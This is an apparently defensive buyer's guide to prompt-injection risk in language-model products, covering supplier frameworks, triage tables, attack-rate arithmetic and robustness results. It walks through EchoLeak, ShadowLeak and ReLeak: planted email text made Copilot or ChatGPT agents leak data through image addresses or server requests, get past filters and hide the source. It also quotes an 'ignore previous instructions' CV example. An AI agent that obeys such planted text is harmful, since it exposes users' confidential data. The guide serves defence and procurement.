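# Assessing Prompt Injection Risk When Buying a Language Model

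## What prompt injection is and who in the supply chain can prevent it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. A language model is a program that predicts what text should follow the text it is given, which is called the prompt. Chatbots, email assistants and coding tools all run on language models. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software weaknesses, lists prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models. In *Prompt Injections* (2026), the Center for Internet Security judged that it is probably a growing threat to state and local governments in the United States.

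An organisation that buys a language model product also takes on its vulnerability to prompt injection, and can usually fix little of it alone. Up to four parties control the defences: the company that trained the model, the company whose servers run it, the company that sells the finished product, and the buyer.

### One stream of text

In a typical business product, the operator (the company that runs the product) writes standing instructions for the model. When a user types a request, the product fetches any outside material the request calls for, such as an email, a web page or a file. Software joins the instructions, request and material into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model processes this sequence and computes at each step which token is likely to come next.

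Developers use labels to mark where outside material begins and ends, and train models to favour the operator's text over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. But the labels are only more text in the same sequence, and training makes a model less likely to follow such an instruction without ruling it out. An instruction anywhere in the prompt can therefore work as a command.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's tool in which the operator instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to the file telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter doesn't see this text, but the model receives it along with everything else and may act on it.

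In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants instructions in content that the model will read while working. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the product. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026), by contrast, uses "jailbreaking" to mean getting a model to violate its safety policies, for example by producing content that its developer trained it to refuse. According to the survey, the categories overlap, since an attacker can use injection to cause a jailbreak, but injection also covers data theft and the misuse of connected tools.

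The user is normally the one attempting a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim and may have done nothing unusual. Figures on how well a model refuses forbidden requests therefore give a buyer poor evidence of how it handles a hostile email.

### EchoLeak, step by step

The best-documented case in a widely used business product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and it can read the mail and files its user can open. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and built a working demonstration. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public material. They did not reproduce it and could not inspect Microsoft's filters, so they inferred some of the details.

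The attacker emailed an employee, who did not have to open the message. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about internal work, Copilot searched for relevant material and put the attacker's email into the same prompt as the internal documents. Microsoft used a classifier to scan incoming text for injection attempts, but the email got past it because Aim Labs had phrased the instructions as a normal business request to a human reader. The email also included an instruction not to mention it in the answer, which hid the source from the employee.

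Copilot could not send email on its own, so the planted instructions made it include an image in its answer to get the data out. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the confidential data. The chat window fetched images automatically, so displaying the answer sent the data to the attacker without a click.

Microsoft had two more safeguards on this route. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the two common link formats in Markdown, the plain-text formatting that Copilot used. The chat window also blocked images from sites outside an approved list, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so Teams forwarded the image request to the attacker. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, anything in Copilot's working context could leak, including the chat history, files it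 had fetched, and the names of users and organisations.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April, completed a fix on its own servers in May and published a notice on 11 June. Microsoft reported no exploitation and required no action from customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and that second kind of link from outside content, and customers reportedly gained options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These repairs closed routes into and out of Copilot, but the model still received instructions and data in one sequence.

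EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot gather data from the inbox and place it invisibly in a link for the user to click. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) counted about a dozen products with the same pattern. Willison calls the underlying condition the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out.

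### Why a complete repair may never come

David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, wrote the December 2025 article against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison many security professionals find natural. Programs use SQL, a computer language, to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a fragment of SQL into a form, the site pastes it into a database command, and the database runs it. The NCSC itself had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

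Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database its command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. Attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent place to put untrusted text. Training, labelling and detection are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks.

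David C instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program with high privileges into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and the people responsible for them can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. Ordinary code outside the model should therefore limit what the system can do. A filter for known phrases is weak protection because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Buyers should be wary of any product whose seller claims to "stop" injection, and a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

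The argument depends on how current models work, so David C says only that injection "may never" be fully mitigated. It would not apply to a future model that kept the two kinds of text apart internally. The argument also covers only the model, and other parts of a product can limit the harm an injection does. If Copilot's chat window had been unable to contact any outside server, directly or through Teams, the EchoLeak data would not have leaked, no matter how thoroughly the email misled the model.

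Copilot's later history fits the NCSC's view fairly well. In 2026 the security firm Varonis showed that an attack named SearchLeak could again extract data with a single click, this time from the enterprise version, which The Next Web noted was supposed to have additional safeguards. In July, *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) described how hidden text in a Word file made Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the new document. This attack can do harm without any data leaving the organisation. Microsoft had already issued two fixes when the article appeared, but neither closed the underlying flaw.

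On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click. Each again began with an unread email. The data left through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code that Copilot ran, and a documented block on outbound traffic failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The researchers, the same team behind EchoLeak, concluded that "too little progress has been made," as quoted in Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026). They knew of no victims, and Microsoft patched the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November.

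None of this shows that Copilot is worse than its competitors. Researchers examine it closely because it is prominent and has access to valuable data. A rival with no published flaws may have had less scrutiny.

### Who controls which defence

The model developer trains the model, the cloud host runs it on its servers, the application vendor builds the product around it, and the buyer deploys the product and connects it to data. One company can fill several of these roles. In EchoLeak, Microsoft was both application vendor and host, while the model came from OpenAI's GPT family, as TechRepublic noted in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

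The defences that David C, Natanzi and Tang, and Reddy and Gujral describe fall to whoever operates the component concerned. In a typical hosted product the division is roughly this:

| Party | Defences it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to favour the operator's instructions; attacking its own model before release | The weights, the training data and its own test results, but seldom the buyer's data or permissions |
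| Cloud host | Access to the running model, rate limits, network rules on its servers | Which model version runs, and the traffic to and from it |
| Application vendor | Which outside text enters the prompt and how it is labelled; filters; connected tools; the sites that the product may contact | Prompts, tool calls and filter decisions, but often little about the model's training |
| Buyer | Which mailboxes, files and accounts to connect; the vendor's settings; staff approval of actions | What staff ask and receive, and traffic on its own network |

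Microsoft, as the application vendor, controlled all the safeguards that failed in EchoLeak. OpenAI could perhaps have made the model harder to mislead, but it could not have removed a Teams service from Microsoft's approved list. A buyer who asks only about the model will miss most of what went wrong.

Buyers did have some control. Aim Labs pointed to data-loss-prevention tags, which label sensitive content to restrict how it is handled, and a setting that keeps Copilot from using external email. Aim Labs thought that an organisation using the default configuration had very likely been at risk. Reddy and Gujral are inconsistent about how much the email setting would have helped. They write that never using mail from unknown senders to answer internal questions defeats EchoLeak "by design", but in their theoretical chart of defences, preferring internal sources by default does not stop the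 leak. These claims can both be right, because never using such mail keeps the attacker's instruction from reaching the model, whereas a default that the user can override may let it through. Ignoring outside email also makes the assistant less useful to anyone whose work arrives by email.

Buyers and providers differ even more in what they can see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Deep Research is an agent, a model connected to tools so that it can read data and act over several steps. Hidden instructions in an email told it to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from the service's own servers, so it could be missing from the user's browser history and from the employer's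 monitoring, even if the employer watched its network closely.

Public vulnerability records help buyers less with hosted services than with installed software. With installed software, a buyer reads the notice, compares the affected version numbers with its own, and updates. The public entry for EchoLeak, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, has the tag "exclusively hosted service" and a dash where the affected version should be, so the buyer has nothing to compare. The severity is also open to judgement. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, partly because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft's notice about a later Copilot flaw, told customers that Microsoft had already fixed the problem, that they had nothing to do, and that the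 notice existed for transparency. Such a notice is useful as a historical record, but it could not have helped a buyer during the months when EchoLeak was open.

A buyer sometimes cannot tell whose model a product uses. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and software. Only 2,008 explicitly listed the models they used, and at first the researchers could find the datasets for just 308. Because these applications come from a community site, the proportions are weak evidence about commercial products. The paper also found that models and datasets have no standard equivalent of the public databases that list known flaws in software libraries, and this gap does affect commercial products.

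### Hosted models and open-weight models

Most buyers use a model through its vendor's interface. Such a model is opaque to the buyer, who can query it but cannot inspect its weights (the numbers that training produced), its training or the safeguards around it. The vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but the buyer has to trust the vendor's claims that the fix works and that nobody exploited the flaw beforehand.

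An open-weight model is one whose weights the buyer can download and run. The buyer then decides which version to run and when to change it. The buyer can also record every prompt and response, test attacks on the model as often as it likes, and disconnect the machine from the internet, which would block the route EchoLeak needed to send data out.

A downloaded open-weight model does not separate instructions from data, and the NCSC's argument applies to it in full. A buyer cannot learn how the model responds to a hostile email by reading the weights, so somebody has to test it. The buyer also takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do, including the filters, the network rules and the repairs.

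Natanzi and Tang list tampered weights, malicious add-ons and unsafe loading code among the risks of downloading a model, with signed files and isolated loading as defences. Ma and colleagues cite malicious models on public sites that got past security scans. They also found that 42.8% of the models in their collection depended on other models, so a buyer may have to trace a model through several earlier versions by different authors.

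A buyer gets few of these advantages when the open-weight model is inside another company's product. If the vendor has modified the model and runs it on its own servers, the buyer may know the model's name and be able to test the public version, but the product itself is as opaque as any other.

Before integration, a buyer can work out for itself which outsiders could put text in front of the model and which data and accounts the product would reach. Only the application vendor can describe the prompt, the filters and every route by which data might leave. The host knows which version is running and what its servers may contact. The developer is the source for information about the model's training and most of the testing before release, but a buyer of a finished product often has no contract with the developer. Independent researchers such as Aim Labs can check some of these answers from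 outside, though Aim Labs told the public about EchoLeak five months after it told Microsoft.

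## Deciding how much scrutiny the purchase needs

Most organisations buy from too many suppliers to examine each one closely, so they sort suppliers into tiers by how much damage a failure could do. They save the expensive checks for the top tier.

Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, describes what security assessments cost in ordinary cybersecurity. The US Department of Defense estimated that a supplier would spend about $14,300 a year assessing itself, or about $37,000 on an outside assessment and certification. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, the department cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. But cheaper checks can miss problems. In 2019, when suppliers only had to attest to their own security, auditors examined nine contractors and found many required controls missing, including some of the most basic.

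Tiers are therefore useful, but the usual ways of assigning them can put a product that is badly exposed to prompt injection in a low tier.

### How the main frameworks sort suppliers

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes guidance on supplier risk that private companies also use. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), usually called SP 800-161, describes how to identify, assess and reduce supplier risk at every level of an organisation, from company-wide policy down to a single system. The current revision came out in May 2022, a few months before the term "prompt injection" existed. NIST updated it in November 2024 and was still basing new guidance on it in July 2026.

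NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, ten of which concern suppliers. In a quick-start guide to those ten, NIST (2024) tells buyers to rank their technology suppliers by criteria such as the product's importance to the business, the sensitivity of the data the supplier handles, and how much access the supplier has to the buyer's systems. Higher-ranked suppliers face stricter security requirements. For example, suppliers of critical products should keep an up-to-date inventory of components.

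Buyers should do some research on the supplier whatever the rank. On 8 July 2026, NIST released its final guide to the minimum reasonable research on a supplier before signing (NIST, 2026). Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026) divide this research into foreign ownership or influence, the origin of the product, resilience, basic security practices, and the supplier's own suppliers. In the 2024 draft, NIST suggested looking for malware on the supplier's public servers, leaked passwords, slow patching and past breaches (NIST, 2024). A supplier could do well on all of these checks and still sell a model that follows malicious instructions in an email.

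One question in the draft, whether several direct suppliers rely on the same company further down the chain, also applies well to language models. A buyer's email assistant, helpdesk chatbot and coding tool may come from three vendors but all run on one developer's model. An injection technique that works on that model could then threaten all three products.

US banks have their own guidance on third-party relationships, issued jointly in June 2023 by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It replaced each agency's separate guidance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management* (2023). The agencies expect closer oversight of suppliers that support "critical activities", meaning those where a supplier's failure could expose the bank to significant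 risk or significantly affect its customers, finances or operations. Before signing, the bank should check, among other things, the supplier's finances, information security, incident reporting and use of subcontractors. The guidance was still the reference point in May 2026, when the Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and three other industry groups published joint recommendations on the future of third-party risk management.

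The separate guidance on managing models does not cover what the supplier guidance leaves out, because the current version explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes how the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with this version on 17 April 2026. Even if it did apply, it would have little force. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they said that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. A bank buying an email agent therefore has to rely on the general supplier guidance, which does not mention prompt injection.

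The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. It puts a technology service in the upper tier if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would materially harm the company's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the terms of its licence. Before signing, the company has to determine which tier the service belongs in, investigate the supplier, and consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one provider. A service in the upper tier also needs stricter contract terms.

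EU supervisors separately designate technology providers that are critical to the financial sector as a whole. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 names, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. The supervisors oversee these companies directly, but a bank still has to assess the product it is buying.

All of these methods mainly measure how much the buyer would suffer if the supplier failed or was hacked. But a prompt injection can arrive through the buyer's own inbox even when the supplier is honest, solvent and well patched. NIST's criteria include the sensitivity of the data and the access to systems, which both matter here, but none of its examples concerns whether strangers can supply text that the product will read. Under DORA, a summarising tool that a few analysts use for convenience would probably not count as supporting a critical function, even if it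 reads confidential files alongside documents from outside the company.

### NIST's unfinished AI guidance

NIST is working on two AI-specific additions, neither of which was complete in late 2026. One applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (December 2025) go through the framework outcome by outcome in the preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. They observe that AI makes buyers more reliant on suppliers for data, computing power and models, but conclude that the method of ranking suppliers by criticality stays the same.

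None of the draft's entries for the ten supplier outcomes mentions prompt injection. In an entry on threat intelligence, Megas and colleagues advise organisations to follow academic publications because new injection techniques are more likely to appear there than in ordinary security sources. The draft also recommends adversarial testing before adopting another company's AI product, but only in the column about AI tools for cyber defence. In the column about securing AI systems generally, it recommends considering the supplier's trustworthiness and the transparency of its data, training and evaluation. The buyer of an email agent would do better to follow the stricter advice and have the product adversarially tested before adopting it.

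The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. In November, its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

The other addition is a set of "overlays", which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. A buyer worried about injection would want the ones NIST plans for language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. So far NIST has offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, according to its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". NIST renamed both projects but left older documents unchanged, so searches may need both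 terms.

According to TechInformed, the US National Security Agency and allied agencies advise organisations to carry out threat modelling, which means working out who might attack an AI system and by what route. This advice is closer to what a buyer needs, and a buyer can do a basic version in an afternoon.

### Three properties that set the level of review

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test of whether the product has access to private data, reads content from outside, and can act or send data out. All three answers depend on how the buyer deploys the product, so the same product can belong in different tiers at two organisations, or in two departments of the same organisation.

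The buyer should count all the private data the product could reach with its planned permissions, including data nobody intends it to use. An assistant that can open whatever its user can open could leak much more when working for a finance director than for an intern.

Outside content is any text that a stranger could have written. Emails and web pages are the obvious examples, but CVs, invoices, support tickets, calendar invitations and shared documents count too. A file store also contains outside content if staff save attachments from outsiders there, but buyers often treat it as internal because only staff can open it.

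The ability to act covers sending messages, making payments, changing records and running code. Sending data out can be much less visible, as with the image request in EchoLeak. A product that displays images or links from arbitrary addresses should count as able to send data out until the vendor shows otherwise.

Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Schoemaker similarly criticizes the US government's 2024 rules on AI risk for putting an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line in the same category as an AI-controlled seeker on a missile. Sorting purchases by model or vendor name makes the same mistake, because it ignores how the model will be used.

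Here is the test applied to three kinds of product, two of them in a narrow and a broad version:

| Product | Private data | Outside content | Can act or send data out | Review for injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summariser: files written by staff, plain-text output | Yes | No | No | Light |
| Internal summariser: whole shared drive, displays images and links | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
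| Customer chatbot: answers from public help pages | No | Yes | No | Light |
| Customer chatbot: looks up orders and issues refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Email agent: reads the inbox, replies and files documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |

The two summarisers could be the same product with different settings. Reviewing the narrow version mainly means confirming that the settings match the vendor's description and that ordinary users cannot change them. If the buyer adds outside documents but keeps the output as plain text, an attacker has no obvious way to extract data but can still corrupt a summary. A corrupted summary may be a minor nuisance in meeting notes but a serious problem in a credit report, so this version deserves something between a light and a full review.

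Anyone who opens the customer chatbot can attempt a direct injection and see each answer immediately. The narrow version can embarrass the company by saying something false or offensive, but it has no confidential data to leak. The risk from the broad version depends largely on whether ordinary code or the model enforces the limits. If ordinary code fetches only the logged-in customer's orders and caps refunds at a fixed sum, a hijacked model can do little to other customers. If the model selects whose orders to fetch, one successful injection could expose every customer's orders. The buyer should also find out where the transcripts go, because if the support team uses a second model to summarise chats, any customer can plant text in an internal system.

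The email agent has all three properties by design, so buyers most need to test this product with their own attacks before signing. A vendor's general assurances are also least useful here.

A light review can stop at confirming the settings and permissions. A full review adds published test results, detailed questions to the vendor, the buyer's own tests, and contract terms about later changes. The test covers only injection, so a buyer should use it alongside the normal supplier ranking and apply whichever tier is higher. A payroll provider is critical even if it uses no language model. A free browser extension that reads an employee's webmail would rank low on spending and importance, yet it may have all three properties.

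The answers can also change without a new purchase. Megas and colleagues note that suppliers increasingly embed AI in existing systems, and that buyers may find it hard to tell which systems have it. A document store that was harmless when the buyer last ranked it may no longer be harmless once the vendor adds an assistant, so buyers should rank a system again when it gains an AI feature.

### Estimating how often attacks would succeed

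A rough calculation helps a buyer judge whether a difference between two products matters. All the inputs in this example are invented.

Suppose an email agent reads 20,000 messages a month from outside the organisation, and 1 in 1,000 contains an injection attempt. That gives 20 attempts a month, or 240 a year. The expected number of successes a year is 240 times the attack success rate, here the share of individual attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^240.

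| Attack success rate per attempt | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 10% | 24 | Over 99.9% |

At this volume, even a 1% attack success rate means a hijacked agent every five months on average, while a 0.1% rate means one about every four years. The buyer would have good reason to pay more for the better model if the rates held up in its own deployment.

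The share of hostile messages matters just as much but is much harder to know, because a buyer can count its incoming messages but some attempts may go unnoticed. If the share were 1 in 10,000, every number in the middle column would fall by a factor of ten. The buyer should run the calculation with a low and a high guess, and distrust any decision that depends on which guess is right.

The calculation also counts every successful attack equally, whether it adds a silly sentence to a draft or forwards a contract to a competitor. What a hijacked agent can do depends mostly on its permissions, which the success rate does not measure.

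### Why a determined attacker breaks the average

The table describes many senders who each try once and have no particular interest in this buyer. Someone who wants this buyer's data will behave differently.

Such an attacker can keep trying, because emails cost almost nothing to send and a failed injection often leaves no trace a recipient would notice. Under the same assumptions, the probability of success within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate, 100 emails give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 emails give 95%. Even at 0.1%, 1,000 emails give 63%.

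An attacker can also practise outside the buyer's system. If the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can often buy a subscription, set up a mailbox and rewrite the message until it works. The first email the buyer receives would look ordinary but may have a success rate close to 100%, whatever the average across a test set. Natanzi and Tang describe this kind of attacker as one who submits many queries and uses the responses to optimise the attack.

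Attempts are also not really independent. Suppose 99 out of 100 phrasings always fail against a model and the remaining one always works. The average success rate is 1%, the same as for a model that fails at random 1% of the time. If senders picked phrasings blindly, about 2.4 attempts a year would succeed against either model in the example. But an attacker who knew the weak phrasing would succeed against the first model all 240 times, and could reuse it on every other organisation with the same product. Repeating any of the other 99 phrasings would never work, so the formula for *k* attempts can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

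The expected number of successful attacks is therefore useful for comparing candidate models and planning for untargeted attacks, but a bank, ministry or law firm that somebody has a reason to target should not use it as a forecast. Those buyers should assume that a patient attacker will eventually succeed, and ask how much damage that would cause.

### A more robust model or a more restricted one

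One kind of advice to buyers is to choose the model that best resists prompt injection. The other is to assume that an attacker can hijack any model and to restrict what a hijacked model could do.

Choosing a robust model lets the product keep all its functions and staff keep working as they do now. In the invented example, moving from a 10% to a 0.1% success rate prevents almost 24 successful attacks a year. A robust model may also be the only option, since the buyer of a finished product can choose between vendors but can seldom redesign the product. But the protection is statistical, and the buyer has to take most of it on trust. David C argues that injection may never be fully fixed, and that applies even to the most robust model on the market.

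In *Agents Rule of Two*, Meta (2025) builds on that argument to propose a restriction. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions. For example, an email agent could read every message but need approval to send anything, or it could act freely but only on messages from trusted senders.

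The rule is easy to apply, but an agent with only two of the properties is not always safe. Willison objected that an agent that reads outside content and can change things may do harm even with no private data to leak, for example by deleting files or posting false information. Injection is only possible when an agent reads outside content, so an agent with that property and either of the others still needs careful review.

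*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the outside content and extracts facts from it, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. If the user asks the agent to forward the latest invoice to the accounts department, hidden text in the invoice cannot add a step that forwards the rest of the inbox, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice.

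In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, against 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss, but somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and if the agent keeps asking for permission, users will get into the habit of clicking "yes". CaMeL also does not stop an attacker from corrupting the content itself, so a summary of a misleading document may still be wrong.

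*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six simpler designs based on the same principle: once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, which would suit a chatbot that directs customers to the right form. In another, a separate copy of the model processes each document and may return only a narrow result, such as a yes or no. If a recruiter's tool were built this way, hidden text in one candidate's application could still win that candidate an interview, but it could not affect the tool's assessments of the other candidates.

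These designs make an agent less flexible. A model limited to twelve actions cannot do a task that requires a different one, and much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to list its tasks in advance. Human approval also takes time. If the invented email agent replied to a quarter of its 20,000 monthly messages and a person spent one minute checking each reply, the checking would take about 83 hours a month, roughly half of a full-time job. A buyer who expected the agent to replace that job should know this before signing.

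Restrictions can also fail. EchoLeak got past Copilot's list of approved sites, and ReLeak got past its block on outbound traffic. But a restriction is usually easier to check than a model's robustness. A buyer can read the list of permissions and test whether the product can be made to contact a forbidden address. The result is less clear when the traffic leaves from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak.

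In the invented example, attacks succeed 0.1% of the time against the unrestricted agent and 10% of the time against the restricted one. The unrestricted agent is still the worse choice on average if each successful attack on it does more than 100 times as much damage. That is plausible when the unrestricted agent can send any file in a mailbox to a stranger and the restricted one can only write a bad draft that a person will read. If an attacker has already found a phrasing that works, the unrestricted agent may lose its advantage in success rate, but a successful attack on it would still do more damage.

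A buyer with an important product in the top tier should therefore settle the restrictions first and drop any candidate that cannot do its job within them. Robustness is then a good way to choose among the rest. It matters most for harm that restrictions cannot prevent, such as a misleading summary that a manager believes.

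## Reading published robustness results

Once a buyer has ruled out the candidates that cannot do the job within its restrictions, it can compare the rest on how well they resist injection. Most of the public evidence is in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model at release. A single card can contain figures that seem to contradict each other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two such figures. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for their developers, estimated that an attacker had an 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts, but the extra attempts explain only part of the gap. If 0.21% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 3% chance of succeeding within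 15. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also more effective.

OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used the same attacker in its internal test, where the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, roughly a threefold improvement. A model tends to do best against the kind of attack it was trained against, so a buyer should give more weight to Gray Swan's outside test.

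### What the percentage counts

Published tests consist of scenarios, each a simulated task with a goal for the attacker, such as getting an agent to forward private messages while it summarises an inbox. Testers make many attempts on each scenario. They can report the share of all attempts that succeeded, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank the same models differently. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test in which models operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 2,800 attempts on each model across 14 scenarios. Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, so Fable 5.1 has the better rate per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%). But Fable 5.1's two failures were in different scenarios, while all five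 of Opus 5's were in the same one, so Opus 5 has the better rate per scenario. Anthropic treats a difference this small as noise.

The rate per attempt is more relevant to a buyer worried about mass mailings, while the rate per scenario is more relevant to one facing a determined attacker, who may need only one success.

A third measure is how often an attack succeeds within *k* attempts at a scenario. The formula used for the invented email agent, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, predicts this from *p*, the success rate for one attempt, but measured rates are often lower. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 also covers GPT-5.6 Sol.

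| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (July card) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan (September card) | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

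The formula assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. Suppose one scenario in ten fails half the time and the other nine never fail. The average rate per attempt is 5%, and the formula gives a 54% chance of success within 15 attempts. But the attacker would almost always succeed on the weak scenario and never on the others, so the measured rate would be 10%.

The error grows with the number of attempts, as the two rows for Opus 4.5 show. The formula fits the Fable 5.1 results well, though they include too few successes to test it properly. Five successes in 7,124 runs imply a success rate of about 1.05% within 15 attempts, and the published figure is 1.0%.

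A buyer should therefore ask for the measured rate at a realistic number of attempts. If the vendor has only a rate for one attempt, the formula usually gives a pessimistic estimate for that set of attacks, but the estimate doesn't cover what a better attacker could do.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Many of the attacks in these tests began in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control. Contestants controlled only some of the content that the agent read, not the user's request. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and the agent's final answer to the user showed no sign of it.

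Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are averages over all the contestants' attempts, including early experiments and beginners' efforts. If contestants had divided their attempts evenly among the models, each model would have faced about 21,000, so even a 0.5% rate would mean roughly a hundred successful attacks. The concealment rule also lowers the rates. An agent that sent a confidential file to a stranger and then mentioned it to the user would have counted as resisting the attack.

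The competition's most useful finding for a buyer is that people could hijack all 13 models. Because the scenarios were simulations, the results do not show how often attacks succeed in real offices.

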